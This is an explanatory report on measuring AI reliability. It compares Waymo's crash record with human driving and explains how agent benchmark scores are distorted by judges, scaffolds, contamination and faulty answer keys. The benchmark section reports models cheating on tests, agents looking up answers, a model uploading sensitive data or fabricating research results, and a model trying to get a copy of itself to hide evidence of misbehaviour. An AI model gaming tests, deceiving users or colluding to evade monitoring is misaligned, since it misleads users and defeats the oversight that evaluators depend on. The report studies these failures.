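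Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe enough by test-driving them before release. Their estimate of 12.5 years now looks dated, because by June 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, had 3,871 cars running its fifth-generation software. On the same assumptions, a fleet that size would cover 275 million miles in about four months. But Waymo's cars collect their miles among the public, so the evidence still arrives after the decision to release them. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), early release may help the cars improve sooner and save more lives overall, but a backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

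### From one long drive to a measured record

Automated driving had impressive demonstrations decades before it had any measure of reliability. In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan whose computer steered for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles. They worked the accelerator and brakes themselves and steered for the remaining 50 miles or so. The system was further from human reliability than that percentage suggests. At the rate in Kalra and Paddock's figures, American roads have about one reported crash for every 185 journeys of that length.

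DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then organised races in which many vehicles drove the same course under the same rules. No vehicle finished the first one, in 2004. In 2005, five of 23 completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. The 2007 race was on the streets of a closed air base, among other moving cars. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon's car won. Each race was much like a benchmark with one attempt per system, so it couldn't show how often a car would finish if it repeated the course.

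Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and reached San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an American institute that insurers fund.

Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. With two failures, the upper bound is 6.3 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate for human drivers in IIHS's study as 4.06. Because the upper bound was above that rate, the first million miles couldn't show that the cars were safer than people, even though their observed rate was about half the human rate. IIHS counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles by the end of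 2024, or 1.28 per million, with an upper bound of about 1.6, which is low enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference.

By June 2026 Waymo's total had reached 271.3 million miles. The company's headline result is 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune). Waymo's cars were in about 182 such crashes, and people driving the same distance in the same places would have been in about 1,023. With that many crashes, chance could move the 82% by only about three percentage points either way, which matters less than errors in the estimate for human drivers.

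### Who the comparable drivers are

Waymo builds its human baseline from police records in four steps.

1. It takes crashes and miles driven from state records for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. Freeways are left out.

2. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. A typical crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are next to a fleet that counts every one of its own cars.

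3. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police.

4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense districts.

Waymo's crash data come from reports that federal rules require regardless of who was at fault. Like police data, they count a car as involved in a crash only if something touched it. If a Waymo brakes oddly and two other cars collide behind it without touching it, neither dataset counts the Waymo as involved.

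The correction for unreported crashes is the easiest step to question, because it relies on a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The reduction in airbag deployments is again 82%, and Waymo makes no correction to the human figures for those. This measure also helps answer the objection that a car with no driver, and often no passenger, has fewer people in it to injure, because a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

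Most of the variation between cities comes from the human drivers.

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

Waymo crashes more often per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but its advantage over human drivers looks larger in San Francisco because the human baseline there is more than three times as high. Judging how dependable the cars are therefore requires Waymo's own crash rate as well as the comparison with human drivers.

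The human baseline also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but no one records how many miles those people drive. It has been able to test whether its cars do well because they are new. Research with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so newness explains very little of the difference.

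IIHS made its own comparison, and most of the work was in making the companies' crash reports comparable with police reports. Companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, IIHS judged that a human driver would have reported only 22% to the police. Comparing the raw counts would have made the automated cars look several times worse than they were.

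On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. The results for all reportable crashes varied more by city, with 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. IIHS still had to rely on mileage that Waymo volunteers. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS considers the federal data too poor to monitor a large expansion.

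There is much less evidence on deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would narrowly miss the 95% test. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has too few miles for a significant result. Its closest measure is crashes with a serious injury or a death. It reports a rate 95% below the human rate, or about three crashes compared with the 58 expected at the human rate.

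### Chosen roads and remote help

The record describes driving under conditions that Waymo and its regulators chose. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather in which a system may drive itself. Waymo attaches a map and a written statement of its approved domain to its filings with California's utilities regulator. Before the state enlarged it in November 2025, the domain covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in the Los Angeles area, mainly the city itself, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

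Waymo's comparison also covers a limited range of weather, since none of its cities has much snow. In May 2026 Waymo stopped its service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of storms, according to SFist (2026), after some cars had driven into floodwater. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes an April case in which an empty car detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. The human baseline is an annual average, so it presumably includes people who drove through such storms while Waymo's cars stayed parked. This favours Waymo, although a few days of bad weather could account for only a small part of an 82% gap.

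The cars can also request more information from a remote worker when they encounter something they can't interpret. Waymo says an outside audit found that this arrangement meets the industry's definition of autonomous driving. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, disputes the word "autonomous" and told Sataua that the cars are "highly automated" with many people behind the scenes. Whichever term is right, the crash rate measures the combined performance of the cars and the staff, so it can't show how well the cars would do alone. The supervised clerk's 1% error rate had much the same limit, because it measured the clerk and the supervisor together.

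### The freeway suspension

Waymo began to offer freeway rides in November 2025 and eventually offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). In April 2026, its cars began to drive into lanes and ramps that road crews had closed. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that the company's safety committee reviewed one such event from 11 April and five from 19 April. Independent failures would rarely cluster like that, but every car was running the same software. According to the recall notice, the events happened because that software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

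Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled all 3,871 cars in June and began gradually restoring the rides in late July. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, the June recall was the company's sixth, and earlier ones were for faults that included driving into floods and responding incorrectly to stopped school buses.

The changes didn't work well enough, and on 5 November three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market but continued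 to give more than half a million rides a week on other streets. The company says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

This doesn't contradict the 82% figure, which covers only ordinary streets. Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison with human drivers, so the regulator suspended the part of the service with the least evidence behind it. It also acted without waiting for a crash. Cars that enter closures at speed will eventually hit something or someone, and counting the entries reveals the problem much earlier than counting injuries.

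Mileage is a poor measure for deciding when the cars should return. Most freeway miles contain no roadworks, so a million miles without an error might include few tests of the fault. To show that the cars handle 99.9% of closures correctly, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an error, all on the repaired software and with enough variety in the signs, cones and lighting to count as separate trials. Reimer makes a similar objection to the 271 million miles, since today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of them. Waymo answers that most of those miles are recent, because the fleet has grown so much, and that it assesses each new release separately.

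### What carries over to other work

Other fields can most directly copy driving's practice of restricting the conditions in which a system operates. An airline could let its AI agent handle only simple fares, pass the rest to a clerk, and widen the range as the evidence grew. A robot in a factory similarly benefits from more restricted conditions than a robot in a home. But the evidence applies only to the conditions in which it was collected, so Waymo's record on streets did not cover freeways.

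The method of counting frequent, minor failures can also be applied from driving to other AI tasks, provided those failures have the same causes as the serious ones. In driving, injury crashes became measurable long before deaths did. Similarly, a bank could count how often a control blocks an agent's proposed payment to the wrong account, without waiting for money to go missing.

Proving reliability takes far less evidence in most office work than in driving, because people fail at office work far more often. If a clerk gets 2% of refunds wrong, the formula requires about 6,200 requests to show a 20% improvement, compared with 11 billion miles for road deaths. If the agent halves the clerk's error rate, about 620 requests are enough. A busy airline could collect those quickly and, unlike with a car in traffic, have staff check every decision before it took effect.

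In office work, the difficulty is more often recognising a failure. A crash leaves damage, an airbag either goes off or doesn't, and public agencies have recorded both for decades. This allowed IIHS to compare Waymo's 50 million miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places. A wrong figure in a market report leaves no comparable evidence, and few employers know how often their own staff make that mistake. Undetected errors are counted as successes, so 3,000 apparently correct reports don't demonstrate reliability if the reviewers would have missed the mistakes.

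Driving is also a single job with a natural unit, repeated billions of times under one set of traffic laws, whereas office work consists of thousands of different tasks, and success at one may be weak evidence of success at another. Showing 99% reliability separately on each of the 18,786 O*NET tasks that Mertens and colleagues started from would take more than 5.6 million attempts without a failure, and each change of model could require repeating many of them.

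## How far do test scores misstate real reliability?

The rule of three works only if a test records every success and failure correctly, and tests of AI agents have errors in both directions. A score is too high if the model cheats, the judge is lenient, the test checks too little, or the model saw the problems in training. It is too low if the answer key is wrong or the scaffold is poor. Such errors have nearly tripled one model's score and almost halved another's, and some have changed which model ranked first.

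### Cheating

METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in a test, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. The 50% time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
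|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The figures differ so much because METR has few long tasks, and those tasks largely determine a strong model's horizon. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data on several long tasks, so the interval becomes too wide to be useful. If the cheating runs count as successes, the fitted success rate doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the length of METR's longest task, which takes a person no more than 30 hours.

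These horizons span a 24-fold range, but the corresponding success rates on 16-hour tasks differ by less than a factor of two. On a logistic curve with the slope METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of 11.3 hours corresponds to 45% success on those tasks, 71 hours to 71%, and 270 hours to 84%.

The choice also changes the ranking. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be slightly behind Opus 4.6 and well behind Claude Mythos Preview, but at 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

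Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to use an agent, because work that passes a test only by cheating is useless to them. It is less suitable for estimating the most a model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. A better correction is to fix the tasks and run them again. The task instructions and the scaffold's prompts may also need fixing, because METR believes they affect how often a model cheats.

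Undetected cheating can also inflate test scores. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a language model to help search the logs from four of them. Many agents had looked up the answers, as they could on GAIA. The search also showed that one of the team's τ-bench scaffolds had leaked data, so the team discarded its results. Some benchmarks now penalise such runs automatically. According to Epoch AI's page *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run on the coding benchmark scores zero if the graders flag it for unfair use of the internet.

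### AI judges

The Remote Labor Index relies on people to judge each project, which is slow and expensive. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an agent that opens the AI's files and the professional's files in the appropriate software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. People had accepted 3.3% of the work from four earlier models, so the Center set the agent's pass mark to accept about the same share. It then applied that pass mark to two newer models.

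| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge accepted GPT-5.5's work on about 43 of 240 projects, and people accepted it on 15. If the people were right, at least roughly 28 of the judge's acceptances were wrong.

Judging a project takes many of the same skills as completing it, including operating 3D and video programs, which current agents do badly. An AI judge would probably have accepted GPT-5.5's convincing picture of a bathroom, for example, unless it opened the misshapen 3D model that the picture was supposed to show.

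Dividing future scores by 2.9 or 2.3 would not correct the problem. Let a be the share of a model's projects that are acceptable. Suppose the judge passes all of those, plus a share f of the unacceptable ones. It will then report

$$\text{judged score} = a + f(1 - a)$$

For the two newer models, f, the share of bad work that the judge accepts, is 11% to 12%. For the earlier models it can't have been much above 3%, because the judge accepted only about 3% of all their work. Newer models' bad work is presumably harder to recognise. If f stayed at 12%, a model with a true automation rate of 41.3% would score 48%, which is only 1.2 times the true rate.

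The judge was much better at ranking models, and its order closely matched people's, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is a perfect match). It could help a developer decide which of two versions is better, although it understated the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. To estimate how much work clients would accept, testers still need people to grade at least a random sample from each new model. OpenAI says its automated grader for GDPval can't fully replace experts either, because it agrees with them about five percentage points less often than they agree with each other.

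### Code that passes tests but isn't usable

Most coding benchmarks run an agent's program on a set of inputs and check the results. These tests can't show whether another programmer could understand the code or safely change it later.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 problems from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the projects' own tests. METR then read 15 of the attempts, including four that had passed, and found that none could be added to the project's code without substantial further work. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that repairing them would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the maintainers had spent on the original problems.

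Four passing attempts is a very small sample, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), addressed both weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

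The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, approval averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

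This error mostly affects the level of the scores, but it may also affect how models rank. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models, which a test of function alone would miss. METR also found that approval was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. But the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

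METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after the maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to grade code changes by the standards maintainers apply. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. They marked some grading criteria as "blockers", meaning they would not merge a change that failed one. Such a change scores zero. Any other change scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

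In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The warnings looked correct on the screen, so an ordinary test would have passed. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainer had made this fault a blocker, meaning that code containing it should not be merged.

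FrontierCode also checks the tests that an agent writes. It runs them on the original, faulty program, where they should fail. If they pass, they can't detect the fault that the agent was supposed to fix.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
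| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The top two kept their places, but SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third to sixth. The table can't show how much of each drop comes from stricter grading and how much from harder tasks. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score so far. At least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's changes must have cleared every blocker, because a change can clear them all and still lose marks for style. A language model grades some of the criteria, so FrontierCode's grading could also be too lenient, as the Remote Labor Index's judge was.

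Weak code causes more trouble when an agent has to keep building on it. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page describes a benchmark in which agents extend their own programs over 196 stages. GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests at 69% of the stages and the full set of tests for a stage at 32%. Under the strictest rule, which also takes earlier stages into account, it succeeded at 16%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the core tests (74%) but slightly lower under the strictest rule (14%). The gap under the strictest rule is four stages, which is too small to rank the two models.

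### Problems the model saw in training

SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public projects, so the solutions are on the internet, where AI developers collect training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce some of the original solutions or details of the problems. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix almost exactly after a short hint.

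Nobody has measured how much this raised scores overall. One indication is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. These problems make up 6% of the benchmark, which is more than the difference in score between many competing models. Model rankings can also change, because developers train their models on different data.

The usual remedy for memorisation is to test on new or private problems, but a lower score on them doesn't prove that a model had memorised the old ones. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 beat GPT-6 Astra by 92.8% to 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on the command line, but lost by 27.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4. SWE-2 may have learned habits that suit the older tasks, or it may be worse at hard ones. Distinguishing these explanations by score would require new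 problems as difficult as the old ones.

### Faulty answer keys

The same audit by OpenAI found errors that lowered scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its older model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. One test required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

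About 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, were faulty. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty problems made up most of the apparent room for improvement.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public problems. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its problems were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If only 70% of the problems are sound, a model that scores 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken problems have tests that check too little, so incomplete work passes. The model may have passed others by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

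Errors were even more common in τ-bench, affecting 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Judging by its scores with and without those tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed only about 32% of them. The original scoring also rewarded the agent that does nothing, so the benchmark can raise a useless agent's score as well as lower a good one's.

Faulty keys do the most damage to the scores of reliable agents. If a share b of the tasks reject correct answers, an agent with a true success rate r will score

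$$\text{score} = (1 - b) \times r$$

If b is 10%, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time will score 18%, so testers may not notice a problem. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time will score 89%, and its error rate will look 11 times as high as it is.

If every model loses the same share, the ranking stays the same. But when the leading models are near the maximum score, their order may depend on which ones happen to pass the faulty tests. To fix this, people need to check the tasks that strong agents pass as well as the ones they still fail. Both of OpenAI's audits focused on tasks that looked suspicious, so they could have missed tests that accept wrong answers without any obvious sign.

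### Weak scaffolds

In CORE-Bench, an agent must reproduce the results of a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. The benchmark's creators at Princeton first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, a scaffold they had built for these tasks, and it scored only 42%. Its score rose to 78% in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, and to 95% after regrading. The creators declared the benchmark solved in December 2025, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

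The grading faults had been harder to notice when the best agents scored about 20%. Opus 4.5 often reached the right result by a method the test's creators hadn't expected, and the automatic grader marked it wrong. The creators checked and accepted eight such answers, and removed one task that was impossible because its data was no longer online.

The change of scaffold also reversed the order of the models. The next table gives the scores before the grading corrections.

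| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 came first in one scaffold and last in the other. Its score changed by only four tasks out of 45, which could be luck, but Opus 4.5 gained 16. According to the leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard*, running the whole benchmark with Opus 4.5 also cost less in Claude Code, at $87, a little over half the cost with CORE-Agent. The creators don't know what caused the jump. They suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, now hinder newer ones.

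The choice of scaffold can also change which company appears to be ahead. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared models in a plain scaffold that only lets them type commands. Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 56.7% to 50.5%. In the developers' own reports, GPT-5.4 was ahead by 57.7% to 53.4%. GPT models scored higher in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, with gains ranging from 4 points for GPT-5.4 to 25 points for the older GPT-5.

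A company's own scaffold doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own scaffolds and found no significant difference in the time horizons of Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples. METR notes that people normally use these products interactively, whereas its tasks run unattended. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended a run by offering more help, although no user was present to reply.

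Small instructions can also affect scores. AssistantBench, a test of web research, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this instruction lowered Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy, because the model sometimes found enough information to answer correctly but gave no answer due to uncertainty.

Even a comparison that uses the same scaffold for every model may be unfair, because that scaffold may suit one model better than another. Testing each model in several scaffolds and publishing all the results gives a better estimate of what the models can do. Companies that want to know how reliable an agent will be should test it in the scaffold they plan to use, even if a better one exists.

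### Evidence from actual use

Logs record what an agent did to reach its result. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents in the simulated airline sometimes charged the wrong credit card. Pass-or-fail scoring counts this the same as any other failure, although a customer would mind it far more than a polite refusal to book. Logs don't record whether a customer was satisfied. Reading millions of them also requires automated searches, which may themselves miss problems.

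OpenAI has tried to estimate how often such serious mistakes would occur in normal work. It had GPT-5.6 Sol redo coding tasks that its employees had given to an earlier model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, in about one task in 400 the model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service or making up research results.

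More than half the time, a benchmark of 240 tasks would contain no such event, so this method can find problems that ordinary tests are too small to reveal. But people at an AI company are not typical users, and they may give clearer instructions than most customers or attempt riskier work.

Incident reports cover rare events that no tester thought of. OpenAI shared some of its internal incidents with METR, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught them. It also warned that fewer reports about a future model could mean that the model had learned to avoid detection. Outsiders depend on the company for this evidence. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

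Incident reports usually omit the number of tasks that went well, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Waymo's crash record is an exception because the company also publishes its mileage, which makes it possible to calculate crashes per mile.

Customer acceptance measures whether the work was good enough for someone to use, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. It is still imperfect. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted, so approval depends partly on who reviews the work. A customer may also accept work with an error that no one notices until months later.

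Records of accepted work leave out failures. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes that OpenAI merged into the public code of Codex between April 2025 and June 2026, and had three AI models estimate how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. If the estimates are sound, this is good evidence that engineers with AI tools can produce a lot of usable code. To measure the agents' reliability, Epoch would also need to know how many attempts the engineers threw away and how much of the merged code they had to fix themselves.

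## Can we forecast when the gap will close?

Forecasts of when AI will match human reliability differ by decades. Extrapolating from METR's software results suggests that agents could succeed at 99% of two-day tasks by about 2028 or 2029. Extrapolating from MIT's survey of written office work puts 99% success in the 2030s. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. These methods start from different measurements, none of which reaches 99%.

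### Extending time horizons

The simplest method assumes that time horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate. METR has three estimates of that rate for the 50% horizon, depending on which models it includes.

| Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (95% confidence interval 107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set of 170 tasks, time horizons doubled every 165 days since 2023. Growth looked faster on the newer set because it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

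The oldest trend has been tested against later models, and it predicted too little progress. METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about one hour. That rate gives roughly four hours by April 2026, but METR measured 17.4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with a lower bound of 8.5. The 131-day rate would have given about nine hours and the 89-day rate about 24, but METR calculated those two rates after most of the growth had happened, so they haven't been tested in the same way. In March, Cotra already thought her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 was too low.

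To forecast reliability from this trend, one has to assume that horizons at higher success rates grow at the same pace as the 50% horizon. The ratio between them then stays constant, and the horizon at success rate p trails the 50% horizon by a fixed time:

$$\text{lag} = D \times \log_2\frac{T_{50}}{T_p}$$

Here D is the doubling time. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, the lag is 2.3 doublings, or ten months if each doubling takes 131 days. The next table gives the lag for each of the three curves described earlier. The logistic and Weibull columns assume the five-to-one ratio, while a constant hazard rate fixes the ratio at about three to one.

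| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 2.2 years | 2.8 years | 3.1 years |
| 99.9% | 3.4 years | 4.1 years | 4.8 years |

Starting from April 2026, agents would reach 99% success on 17-hour software tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2029. The date depends more on the doubling time than on the choice of curve. With the logistic curve, a doubling time of 89 days gives early 2028, and 196 days gives mid-2030.

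So far the ratio has held roughly steady. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) note in *Timelines Forecast* that the 80% horizon doubled every 7.5 months from 2019 to 2025, compared with every 7 months for the 50% horizon. At those rates the ratio would grow by about 60% in six years, so the lag would lengthen slowly. But this evidence doesn't cover reliability levels above 80%. If careless mistakes cap success at 99.5%, models will have no 99.9% horizon, however much their other horizons grow.

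The trend may also speed up. In its January note, METR accepts that an AI able to do everything people can do would arguably have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. METR adds that forecasts depend heavily on how much faster, but there is little data on this. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10, the horizon would become infinite after ten times the first doubling time. With his estimate of a 4.5-month doubling time in March 2025, that would happen in December 2028. The human-relative projection described earlier also relies on a curve that reaches infinity on a set date. Yet an agent with an infinite 80% horizon could still fail one in five tasks of any length.

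However, some of the fast growth since 2023 may have been unusually easy, because the best models were crossing the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. ErnestScribbler found that most errors in the human times have little effect on the doubling time, but couldn't test one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to its better testers, those tasks would look too short, which could change the growth rate. METR can't easily use the same tasks to check whether the trend is continuing, since its *Progress Report* (2026) described them as nearly saturated in February.

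A bigger problem is that the software trend may not apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projected 80% horizons with those inside OpenAI and Google, and found the projections were 33 to 41 times as long. That is about five doublings, so everyday work would be less than two years behind if it improved at METR's rate. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the projections between June and October. The comparison has weaknesses, though. Naam had no equivalent data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead, and if some of the tasks staff delegated were impossible, they would lower the 80% horizon of even an excellent agent.

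### Extending failure rates

Mertens and colleagues forecast success rates directly, so they don't have to choose a horizon. In their survey of written work, the leading models' failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. They project that by 2030 the best models will complete most of the survey's tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time, with shorter tasks at the top of that range. They project 85% to 96% for work at least as good as an average worker's, and 78% to 91% for work that is better than average.

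Whether 99% success follows soon after depends on how one extends the trend. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the failure rate was about 30% in the third quarter of 2025. Reducing it to 1% takes about 4.9 halvings. If each halving takes 2.2 to 2.8 years, the success rate would reach 99% between 2036 and 2039.

The model behind the 2030 projection gives an earlier date. It assumes that the odds of success, not the failure rate, change by a constant factor each year. Their published halving times imply that the odds grow about 1.5-fold a year. With δ as the yearly rise in the logarithm of the odds, about 0.42, the time for failures to halve at success rate p is roughly

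$$\text{halving time} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\delta\, p}$$

This shrinks from 2.4 years at 70% success to under 1.7 years near 100%. On that basis, success would reach 99% in about 2034 on the 90-minute tasks and between about 2032 and 2036 on the full range of tasks. Mertens and colleagues similarly suggest near-perfect success at average-worker quality by 2035, though this estimate is much more uncertain than their figures for 2030.

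The data don't show which version is right, because the predicted success rates for nearly all the tasks Mertens and colleagues observed lie between 44% and 67%. They tried another curve and got similar results for 2030, but two curves that give the same date for reaching 90% success can still differ by years on the date for reaching 99%.

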